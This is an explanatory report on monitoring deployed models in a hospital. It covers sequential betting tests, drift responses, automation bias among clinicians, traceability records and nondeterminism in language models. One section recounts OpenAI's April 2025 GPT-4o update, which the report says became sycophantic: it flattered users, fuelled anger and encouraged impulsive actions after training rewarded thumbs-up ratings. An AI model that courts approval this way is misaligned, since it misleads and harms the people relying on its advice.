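Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, explains that a rule averaging ten years before a false alarm may still be certain to give one eventually. It could reach that average by giving a false alarm on the first day half the time and after 20 years otherwise. Ramdas shows that the restarted scores that Shin and colleagues describe can't behave like this, because their chance of a false alarm within the first *t* cases is at most *t* divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 12,000 and 1,200 cases a year, the chance of a false alarm in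 the first year is at most 10%.

The hospital can also keep the original 5% lifetime limit by spreading its bet over many starting dates. For example, it could start a new score each month, giving month *m* a share of 6/(π²*m*²) of the original stake, so that the shares add up to 1. It then raises an alarm when the sum of the scores reaches 20.

| Method | Limit on false alarms | True cases needed if failure starts on day one | True cases needed if failure starts after a year |
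|---|---|---|---|
| One score, alarm at 20 | 5% chance over the system's lifetime | 67 | 1,060 |
| A new share each month, alarm at a total of 20 | 5% chance over the system's lifetime | 79 | 194 |
| Restarted score, alarm at 1,200 | At least 1 year on average | 160 | 160 |
| Restarted score, alarm at 12,000 | At least 10 years on average | 212 | 212 |

These figures assume that the miss rate doubles to 20%. Monthly shares look like the best choice for the first year or two. They slowly become less sensitive because each new month gets a smaller share. However, Dubey and Huo show that when a monitor spreads its bet over start times, the limit on the average delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the failure. A restarted score stays equally sensitive for as long as the hospital runs it, which suits a team that expects to investigate an occasional false alarm.

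These methods need few assumptions about the data. Shin and colleagues tracked the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game over eight seasons, assuming only that it never exceeded 80. With a threshold of 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, the method detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. According to the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), for many problems of this kind no earlier method had a proven limit on the frequency of false alarms.

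### Any change or harmful change

The test above counts missed cases, so it checks for harm, while other tests check for any change in the data. A *conformal test martingale* ranks each new case by how unusual it is compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The test keeps a score that grows if certain ranks turn up too often. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes retraining a model when such a score passes a threshold. In one of its experiments, the scores started to climb soon after the data changed and reached about 10⁷⁰.

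A test that detects any change may also respond to harmless ones. Dubey and Huo altered a model's scores in three ways that left every miss unchanged. The conformal test raised an alarm in 14%, 96% and 97% of runs, while their monitor, which counts misses, raised one in 0.3%. Neither test was wrong, since the scores had changed, but a hospital that retrained its classifier after each conformal alarm would do a lot of unnecessary work.

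*Sequential risk monitors*, which watch for harm, depend on how their designers define harm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) both compare the model's average error since monitoring began with its error under the original conditions. An average over the whole period is slow to reflect late failures. Suppose the hospital tolerates an average miss rate of up to 12%, and the classifier's rate jumps from 10% to 20% after a year. The average doesn't pass 12% until three months and 300 true cases later, so even a perfect test of that average would take that long to detect the problem.

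The hospital can use both kinds of test. If a test on the scans alone detects a change, the hospital can label recent cases and then use the slower count of misses to decide whether to raise the alarm.

### Monitoring through a change of model

Replacing the classifier can also increase the risk of a false alarm. If the hospital starts a new score for every version and always raises an alarm at 20, each version has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over ten versions, the chance of at least one could reach 40%.

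Dubey and Huo designed a monitor whose guarantee survives any number of replacements. They apply it to a question-answering service that returns a short list of possible answers, and count a miss when the list leaves out the correct one. The operator follows these steps:

1. Choose the next version of the system.
2. Only then, collect fresh labelled examples and use them to set the version's threshold and its allowance, which is an upper limit on its miss rate.
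3. Charge every attempt at this, including abandoned ones, to a single error budget.
4. Continue the existing score under the new version, using the new allowance.

If the total error rate is 5%, the operator might reserve 2.5% for allowances that are wrong by chance and 2.5% for the score, which would raise the alarm threshold from a score of 20 to 40. Limiting the total error rate is important because errors in the allowances add up too. If each of 100 independent allowances had a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one would almost certainly be wrong.

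Dubey and Huo tested the monitor by replaying a small language model's answers to multiple-choice questions. At a total error rate of 5%, it raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. In another experiment, they replaced the model with a smaller one. The new model's average miss rate was 9.9%, just under the 10% target, when they set its threshold using fresh examples, but 16.4% when they used the old model's scores.

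Continuing the score across replacements also preserved evidence that restarting would have discarded. In runs with a replacement every 100 questions and a miss rate 4 points above the allowance, the continuous monitor detected the excess 99.9% of the time. Monitors that restarted at each replacement, and shared the same error budget, detected it less than 5% of the time.

The monitor gives weaker protection than the 10% target suggests because it compares the miss rate with the allowance, which is higher. In the experiment with the smaller model, 100 fresh examples supported an allowance of 17.5%, so the miss rate could have risen to 17% without justifying an alarm. At the same confidence level, the 2,000 true cases in the hospital's change control plan would support an allowance of just under 12%, but someone still has to label those cases for each new version.

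### Finding out what changed

A rise in missed cases can have several causes. The hospital should first check the incoming scans for faults, then see whether the misses come mostly from one scanner or group of patients. Running the old and new versions of the model on the same recent scans would show whether an update caused the rise.

The hospital also needs to know whether the classifier's scores are just too high or too low, or whether they no longer distinguish patients with the disease from those without it. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) makes this distinction for models that predict which mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, so the model predicts too few early repayments even if it still ranks the loans correctly. Xu's test takes the number of early repayments each month as given and checks only whether they came from the loans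 with the highest scores. A separate test tracks the overall level of early repayments.

Xu ran these tests on a public sample of US mortgages, starting in January 2016. The level test raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The main test of the ranking relationship, which has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, raised none for either model through the end of the data in August 2025. Under Xu's scheme, the lender should therefore have adjusted the predicted level, but the main ranking test gave no reason to review the model itself.

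A restarted test, which looks for any change in that relationship, did raise an alarm for the frozen model in April 2018 and for the retrained one in August 2019. These alarms deserved attention, because when Xu simulated an unchanging relationship over the same months, the test gave a false alarm in only about 2% to 4% of runs. The test's guarantee alone, an average of at least 20 months between false alarms, seems too weak for a period of almost ten years.

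### When a response makes matters worse

**Recalibrating** adjusts the scores or the threshold without changing the model. It takes little work and relatively few labels, and would have suited the London breast screening system, which still separated cancers from normal scans. It works poorly if the model has become worse at telling ill people from healthy ones. Suppose sensitivity falls to 80% while specificity stays at 90%. If the scores of healthy and ill people follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold to restore 90% sensitivity would cut specificity to 80% and double false alarms from 190 to 380 a month.

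**Retraining** is the natural response when the relation between scans and disease has changed and the hospital has enough labels from after the change. It does harm if the new data come from a faulty scanner, because the model learns the fault, or if the change is temporary. It also may not help a model that performed poorly from the start. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) trained a program to decide when to update a model that predicts flight delays. The program updated the model in 1.6% of periods and achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for a fixed schedule. But under every policy, the model's balanced accuracy was close to that of guessing. When they rewarded the program for raw accuracy instead of F1, it made about 169 updates instead of 8, and the model's F1 was lower.

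**Restricting use** works well when the failures are concentrated. If the classifier fails on scans from one new scanner, radiologists can read those scans while the classifier handles the rest. The hospital can also let the classifier decide only the cases it is most confident about. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied confidence thresholds for models that choose among written options. When a change made the model worse, rechecking the threshold every period maintained the target accuracy more often than an automatic retraining loop did. An old threshold can give false reassurance. A threshold they set on English text to guarantee 95% accuracy met that guarantee in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

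**Rolling back** to the previous version is quick and helps if an update caused the problem, but it makes matters worse if the patients or scanners have changed. In the earlier example, sensitivity fell from 90% to 89% after an update. A hospital that blamed the update and rolled back would get only 86%, because the old version did worse on this year's scans. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) also warns that an automatic rollback can silently restore a model that was updated because of its known faults.

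**Switching off** is right when the system does more harm than whatever would replace it. A hospital can easily stop using a program that drafts discharge letters, because doctors can write the letters themselves. The scan-reading classifier is harder to replace. Suppose its sensitivity has fallen to 80%, but radiologists rushing through 2,000 extra scans a month would catch only 75% of cases. Switching it off would then raise missed cases from 20 a month to 25.

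### Automatic rules for choosing

Sadeghian and colleagues built a rule that chooses between retraining, alerting a person and rolling back. It retrains only if a detector has found drift, at least 70% of the training window has labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If a detector finds drift but either of the other conditions fails, the rule alerts a person. A retrained model first handles 20% of cases and then all of them. The rule restores the old model if the new one does clearly worse or the inputs look corrupted. After a rollback caused by corrupted inputs, it blocks retraining until the data look clean or a time limit passes.

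They compared this rule with six simpler policies on 13 data streams, awarding a point for each correct prediction and deducting points for each action. They had expected their rule to do best on every stream, but it didn't. When retraining lost no more points than one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was to retrain either on a schedule or whenever the detector found drift. On four streams, the rule beat both of these policies and doing nothing, but only when the deduction for retraining was large. On one of the four, for example, the deduction had to equal the loss from between 41 and 1,013 wrong predictions.

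At the low price, removing the trial stage, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved results on 11 of the 13 streams, because the trials had rejected many updates that would have helped. Retraining after every detection did better even on a stream with subtly corrupted inputs, which the team had designed to show the value of rollback. The corruption was permanent, so a model trained on corrupted inputs was probably suited to the inputs it would keep receiving.

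These results are a poor reason for a hospital to abandon trials. The scoring treated all errors as equally serious, whereas a missed disease is usually worse than a false alarm, and 12 of the 13 streams came from only five original datasets. The results do show that a hospital should count how many good updates it rejects because of trials, as well as how many bad ones.

The rule would also be slow at the hospital because it requires waiting for labels before retraining and again in both trial stages. With a 30-day label delay, its formula gives a full cycle of about 12,800 scans, or more than six months. Only about 30 of the 600 scans in the final stage would be true cases.

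The hospital therefore needs a temporary response while it prepares a lasting one. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit is below a set threshold, the system may make only adjustments that take few resources, such as recalibration. If it is above the threshold, the system passes cases to people and schedules a rollback or retraining.

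On tissue images from several hospitals, with a threshold of 20%, this system had no safety violations, compared with 46 when the monitor only raised alarms and 9 when the model was retrained on a schedule. It recovered from drift in 62 steps, compared with 210 for alarms alone and 96 for scheduled retraining. Its total cost was 24.6 units, compared with 3.2 and 41.5, though these totals depend on the cost that Lamaakal and colleagues assigned to each action.

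Unlike the betting test, which assumes that the classifier is acceptable until the evidence shows otherwise, their system restricts the classifier until there is evidence that it is safe. This is a sensible precaution when people have time to take over, but a shortage of labels alone can trigger it. If the hospital has labels for only ten recent true cases and the classifier missed one, an ordinary 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 39%, so the system would hand over every case to the radiologists, even if the classifier was working exactly as it did at release.

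## What users contribute and where their judgement fails

A monitor that hands doubtful cases to radiologists relies on them to judge those cases better than the classifier does. Users have other jobs in verification and validation, such as saying what the system is for and noticing that it has changed. They know things about their patients and work that developers can't learn from the data, but they make predictable mistakes when they judge a machine's advice.

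### What users know before release

*Radiologists in the loop* (Scheek, Rezazade Mehrizi and Ranschaert, 2021) is based on interviews with managers and technical staff at eight companies that develop AI for radiology. Radiologists tested algorithms at six of the companies, suggested the clinical problem at four and labelled data at three. They made the decisions about the problem and the product's requirements at only one. They were often absent when developers designed the interface and worked out how the product would fit into a radiologist's day. Companies with a technical background tended to involve radiologists late, which sometimes caused major difficulties.

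Users are best placed to say which errors are unacceptable. *Development and deployment of a histopathology-based deep learning algorithm for patient prescreening* (Juan Ramon, Parmar and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that predicts from an ordinary microscope slide whether a bladder tumour has certain genetic alterations, so that doctors can skip a slower molecular test for patients who probably don't have them. A false alarm leads only to a molecular test, which corrects it, but a missed case could keep a patient out of a trial of a drug that might help. The clinical and trial teams therefore required a sensitivity of at least 90%, while the target for specificity was only 30%. A developer looking at overall accuracy might have set very different targets, because only about 15% of these patients have the alterations.

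On archived slides, the algorithm found 133 of 150 true cases (88.7%), two short of the target, and its specificity was 31.8%. The team deployed it anyway. A shortfall of two cases could easily be due to chance, but a team that waives its own acceptance criterion should at least record why.

Users also know which groups of patients are common locally and hard to assess. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* describes a site that tested a mammography product on its own scans, from a population that included many women with a history of breast cancer or a high risk of it. The team chose four groups of 200 scans:

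- cancers that radiologists had found;
- scans that radiologists had passed, from women diagnosed with cancer within 18 months;
- scans from women without cancer who had not had breast-conserving treatment;
- scans from women without cancer who had.

With 200 scans in a group, the site could measure a rate of about 90% to within 4 percentage points, even for women who have had this treatment.

### Trying the system in daily work

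Before the bladder-cancer algorithm went live, Juan Ramon and colleagues ran it in shadow deployment for a month. It received 17 slides, could not read two of them, and returned results in about an hour. The test showed that the software worked, but not what physicians would do with it.

The team then made the predictions available at 89 sites. In six weeks, the algorithm predicted that five patients did not have the alterations, and physicians cancelled the molecular test for one of them. Physicians had 48 hours to read the prediction on one website and cancel the test on another. Five patients are too few to establish how often physicians would cancel tests, but the expected benefit depended heavily on that rate. The team had projected that the algorithm could avoid 29% of molecular tests. If physicians cancelled only one in five of those, it would avoid about 6%.

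An accurate system may also fail to improve the work it supports. In *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026) contrast two studies of emergency brain imaging. In a trial with 243 stroke patients, software that detected blocked arteries and alerted the treatment team cut the time before clot removal began by 11 minutes. In the other study, software that flagged bleeding in the brain did not speed up radiologists' reports.

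Users can affect a model's accuracy because they often produce its inputs. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators used ultrasound to scan the same five patients. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators. With five patients, one error changes an operator's result by 20 percentage points, so the true range is probably narrower. A test on a stored set of good images would not have revealed this variation.

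### Reviewing outputs and reporting faults

Users of a deployed system see context that its developer does not. A doctor who reads a draft discharge letter may know that the patient stopped taking one of the listed drugs yesterday. But the doctor must also be able to act on that knowledge. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), reviewers need authority, expertise, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and the intervention must be practical in the time available.

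A low number of fault reports is weak evidence that a system works. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may stay silent about a decision because they don't know the procedure for objecting or fear the consequences. It recommends also checking whether the procedure is easy to use, how long cases take and how often an objection leads to a correction.

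Users are especially unlikely to report that an alarm failed to sound. *MDEF-AI* proposes the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that a patient is safe. This tendency becomes more dangerous as users trust the system more. A radiologist who relies on the scan-reading classifier has no particular reason to look again at the scans it did not flag.

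### How wrong advice affects experts

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people would notice a failing system. They asked 48 participants, of whom 18 were final-year medical students and the rest doctors, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave advice, and the researchers told participants that it had been 96% accurate in validation. They then made it steadily worse:

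| Recordings | Accuracy of the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% |
| 11–20 | 60% |
| 21–30 | 50% |
| 31–40 | 0% |

Participants' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to answer before they saw the advice, and those unaided answers did not get significantly worse, so the advice probably caused the decline. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

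Making people commit to an answer before seeing the advice did not help in this study, although it is often proposed as a way to keep them alert. In the last block, participants who had answered first ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. As the system failed, participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the system.

A real fault would seldom take a system from 90% to zero in 40 cases. But a slower decline might be even harder to notice, and doctors on a ward have less time than participants in a quiet room. The betting test from the scan-reading example uses only simple arithmetic and would have done much better than the participants. Applied to all errors with the same stakes, it would have raised an alarm during the third block if someone had supplied the correct answers.

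Training doctors about AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output.

In this trial, each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. About 70% of participants in both groups used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Because half of the altered group's recommendations were still sound, the loss on the cases with flawed advice was probably larger than the average difference between the groups.

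Warnings about particular outputs may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians took a similar test with ChatGPT-5.1. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green rating averaged from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The three rating models would also miss any error they shared.

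Experience only partly protects users from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 80% when the suggestion was correct to 20% when it was wrong among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

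Over-reliance on AI can also change a doctor's plan for a patient without changing how the doctor categorises the scan. In the breast-imaging simulation *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists sometimes categorised a scan correctly despite a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI. An audit of categories alone would have counted these cases as successes.

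How well people correct an error can also depend on its direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 and told them whether it came from a colleague or an AI system. The work deserved either 8 or 2, and a list showed which answers were right. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had given it than if they thought a colleague had. When it was too generous, the stated source made no significant difference. A hospital that tests its reviewers only with planted errors in one direction could therefore miss a weakness in the other.

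People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies have found that people distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants scored 81%, but would have scored 90% if they had always followed the system.

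### What an override rate can mean

Many organisations count how often reviewers override a system, because the count is easy to collect. But the same count can arise in very different circumstances. Suppose doctors review 1,000 draft discharge letters and change 20 of them:

| Drafts with a serious error | Errors the doctors correct | Good drafts the doctors spoil | Letters changed | Wrong letters sent |
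|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

The override rate is 2% in every row, but the reviewers are excellent in the first row and miss four out of five errors in the second. In the third, the hospital would send fewer wrong letters without review.

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If overrides fall from 2% to 1% after an update, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have started approving them without reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that reviewers start rubber-stamping when they have too many cases to review. It recommends auditing a sample of the outputs they accepted, asking them to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and making sure that speed targets don't penalise overrides. A hospital can combine this audit with the random sampling it already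 uses to estimate the error rate.

The most informative record includes the user's first judgement, the system's output and the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping all three so that a hospital can count how often the system helped and how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one. The hospital still needs the correct answers, and recording a first judgement takes time. In the heart-sound experiment, this step didn't make participants more accurate, but it let the researchers see that the advice was harming their performance. A hospital could therefore ask for a first judgement on a random sample of cases to measure the effect of the advice, without expecting this step to protect patients.

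### When a better model makes a worse team

Users who work with a system for long enough learn where it tends to fail, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this with a game in which online workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective. An AI adviser was right 80% of the time. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also get the right answer without the adviser, for no gain or loss.

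Workers who accepted every recommendation from the AI system, Marvin, earned nothing on average, so they could make money only by learning where it failed, such as on blue squares. After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers earned more if the new version made no new errors, but if it did, they earned less than workers whose Marvin had not improved.

The payments show how large the loss can be. A worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails accepts its advice on the other 80% of objects and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the update moves all of Marvin's errors to objects where she trusts it. She now accepts correct advice on 65% of objects and wrong advice on 15%, so her average falls to:

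0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

A worker's earnings recover only as she learns the new pattern. The workers in the game found out immediately whether each decision was right, but at the hospital labels arrive after 30 days, so radiologists would take much longer to relearn.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which is 100% minus the rate of negative flips. Compatibility can be very low. When they trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its area under the ROC curve rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but it kept only 40% of the smaller model's correct answers. They propose adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version got right:

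total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on those cases

A larger λ makes the update more compatible. In the experiments, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more.

Rolling back an update can disrupt users a second time. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models that judge whether search results are relevant. With one set of instructions, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. Users who had got used to the new version would have to adjust to more new errors after the rollback than they did after the update.

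It therefore helps to tell users what has changed, especially where the new version does worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that suppliers of language models publish release notes but rarely disclose this information, so developers have to work it out afterwards. A change control plan may require a manufacturer to notify hospitals of an update, but if the notice reports only a better average, radiologists would not learn from it that the classifier has become worse on some scans.

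How a supplier shows the change also affects whether users judge it correctly. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) analysed results from 280 people who corrected a simulated agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the researchers offered an updated agent and warned that it might be worse. Some participants watched the old and new agents on the board they had just corrected. When the update was harmful overall, 42.0% of their choices were right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Others watched the agents on the board where their scores differed most, and made the right choice 72.7% of the time.

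The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which display worked better. The researchers needed to know both agents' scores before they could choose the more useful board. A supplier could use the same approach to explain its test results to users, but it would still have to do the testing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

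OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave users' approval too much weight when it updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The new version's responses were *sycophantic*, or too geared towards pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of users' feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a training reward for responses like those users had given a thumbs-up. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

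Before release, the company had three relevant kinds of evidence:

- **Offline tests**, which ran the model on stored questions, generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems.
- **A trial with a small share of users**, called an A/B test, suggested that people liked the new version. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.
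- **Expert testers**, who spent time talking to the model, did not name sycophancy as a problem. But some were worried about its tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released an update that had good test results despite a few subjective doubts, mainly because of positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days' exposure affected a large number of people.

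The failure was partly one of verification, because OpenAI's written specification for its models already discouraged sycophancy but no release test checked for it. OpenAI also gave less weight in release decisions to problems with a model's general behaviour than to the results of safety tests, which focused on harm by malicious users.

The company promised to change this. It said that it would:

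- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even on the basis of qualitative evidence and even if A/B tests look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other offline tests and A/B tests;
- give more weight to expert testers;
- let some users volunteer to try certain versions early;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

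### Users' approval and users' interests

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured much the same thing the training had rewarded. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn more of them in a trial, whether or not its answers are better for people. The expert testers' doubts were vague, but they came from a different kind of judgement, so they could reveal a problem the ratings could not.

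A user's approval can still be good evidence that an answer served their interests when they can see whether it worked. A programmer soon finds out if suggested code fails to run. Someone who asks whether to leave a job or stop taking a medicine may not learn for months whether the advice was good, and in the meantime may prefer the answer that agrees with them.

OpenAI said at first that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret the advice they got, but less when they never discover it was bad or come to depend on a system that always agrees with them. Early trials with volunteers have a similar weakness if the company asks only whether they like the new version.

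The people who use a system may also differ from the people it affects. Doctors might approve of an assistant that writes short, confident discharge letters because they can sign them quickly, and patients might like letters that leave out bad news. Neither group's ratings would show whether patients took the right dose after going home. The hospital could check this by phoning a random sample of patients a week later and comparing what they are taking with what the doctor prescribed.

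## Tracing a result to the version and data that produced it

Suppose the hospital phones a patient a week after she goes home and finds that she is taking ten times the right dose because her discharge letter gave the wrong dose. The hospital must find out whether the assistant wrote that dose or the doctor typed it while editing, and which other patients' letters may contain the same mistake. The assistant may have changed since the letter was written, so finding out depends on what the hospital recorded at the time.

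*Traceability* is the ability to link an output to the version, data, requirement and test evidence behind it. A hospital may want it for three purposes:

- **To reproduce an output**, by running the system again and getting the same letter.
- **To explain an output**, by identifying the version and inputs that produced it.
- **To link a version to its evidence**, by finding the requirements it had to meet and the tests it passed.

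Reproducing a result, listing everything a model version produced, and finding out whether that version was tested are separate tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. If a supplier has withdrawn a model, the hospital can't rerun it but can still list the letters it generated. A hospital might also reproduce a letter exactly and then discover that nobody had tested the version that generated it.

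### What to record

| Item | What to keep | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The file itself, or the supplier's exact name for the version | All three |
| Code | The version of every program between input and output | All three |
| Settings | Thresholds, limits on length, and the amount of random sampling | All three |
| Training-data lineage | Which examples trained the version, where they came from and who labelled them | Explaining; linking to evidence |
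| Prompt | The full text, including standing instructions | Reproducing; explaining |
| Retrieved documents | The version of each document and the passages used | Reproducing; explaining |
| Memory | The saved notes as they stood when the system read them | Reproducing; explaining |
| Random seed | The number that determines the sequence of random choices | Reproducing |
| Hardware | The type and number of chips, and the software that runs the model on them | Reproducing; finding faults |
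| Human edits | The draft, the final text, and who changed it and when | Explaining |

The hospital should also save the output, because it may never be able to recreate it.

A manufacturer has to keep a model's parameters as well as its training data and code, because it can't rely on the data and code alone to rebuild the model later. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) says that the same data, code and algorithm may produce a different model, because training involves chance. If a hospital reports that some of its labels were wrong, the manufacturer can use the data's lineage to find every version trained on them.

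China's medical-device regulator asks manufacturers for a traceability table. According to Liu and Yu, the table connects the algorithm's requirements, design, source code, tests and risk management. A reader can start from a risk, such as missing disease in patients with implants, and find the test that addresses it. Outsiders may not be able to do this. Liu and Yu checked the public summary for one approved breast-ultrasound product against seven items in the regulator's guideline, and traceability was the only one missing.

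### Investigating a missed case

In the scan-reading example, the hospital might keep this record for one patient:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scan | Number 48213, taken on 14 March with a type B scanner |
| Image fingerprints | One for the original image, one for the converted image that the model received |
| Model parameters | Version 2, trained on dataset 7 |
| Image-conversion code | Version 5.2, installed on 2 March |
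| Threshold | Flag scores of 0.20 or more |
| Hardware | Server 3, with its chip type and software versions |
| Output | Score 0.11, not flagged |
| Human decision | The radiologist read the scan as normal |
| Label | Disease, received on 13 April |
| Test evidence | Parameters 2 with code 5.1: passed in January. With code 5.2: none |

A *fingerprint*, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one pixel of an image changes its code, so the hospital can use the code to confirm that an archived image is the one the system used.

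The hospital first reruns the recorded version on the original image and gets 0.11 again. It then changes one part at a time. With the older conversion code, 5.1, the score is 0.34, which is above the threshold. The new code shrinks images from type B scanners too much, and small signs of disease disappear. The parameters were the same, but the new code made the combination a new version. Nobody noticed the problem because, according to the last row of the record, staff had installed the code as a routine update and had not repeated the integration tests.

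The hospital can now look for other affected patients. It processed about 2,800 scans in the 42 days from 2 March to 13 April. If a quarter came from type B scanners, the fault affected about 700 patients. The hospital already has labels for about 200 of them, but not yet for the other 500, who were scanned in the last 30 days.

About 25 of those 500 patients have the disease. If the fault cut sensitivity to 60%, the classifier missed ten of them. Rerun with the old conversion code, it should catch seven or eight of the ten, some weeks before their labels arrive. If the hospital had not recorded the scanner and conversion code used for each scan, it would have had to recheck all 2,000 unlabelled scans, and might not have known what to change before rerunning them.

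Most investigations will find no fault of this kind. The classifier misses ten cases a month even when it works as expected, and an ordinary miss will usually get a low score from both versions of the code.

### Why a language model's answers vary with sampling turned off

The hospital could reproduce the scan's score because the classifier gives the same answer each time. Language models' answers are harder to reproduce because the models usually choose each *token* (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Saving the random seed allows someone to repeat those choices, and setting the *temperature* to zero makes the model always pick the most probable token. Even with these measures, the same prompt can produce different answers.

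Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a sum can affect its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A common explanation is that a chip's many processing cores finish in an unpredictable order, and so add numbers in an unpredictable order. In September 2025, an AI company published a different account, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Repeating one typical calculation 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave identical results, although many cores were working at once. The company traced the variation to the way that servers group requests:

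1. A server processes requests from several users together, in a *batch*.
2. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding.
4. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can decide which one comes first.
5. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too.

The answer a user gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. This produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

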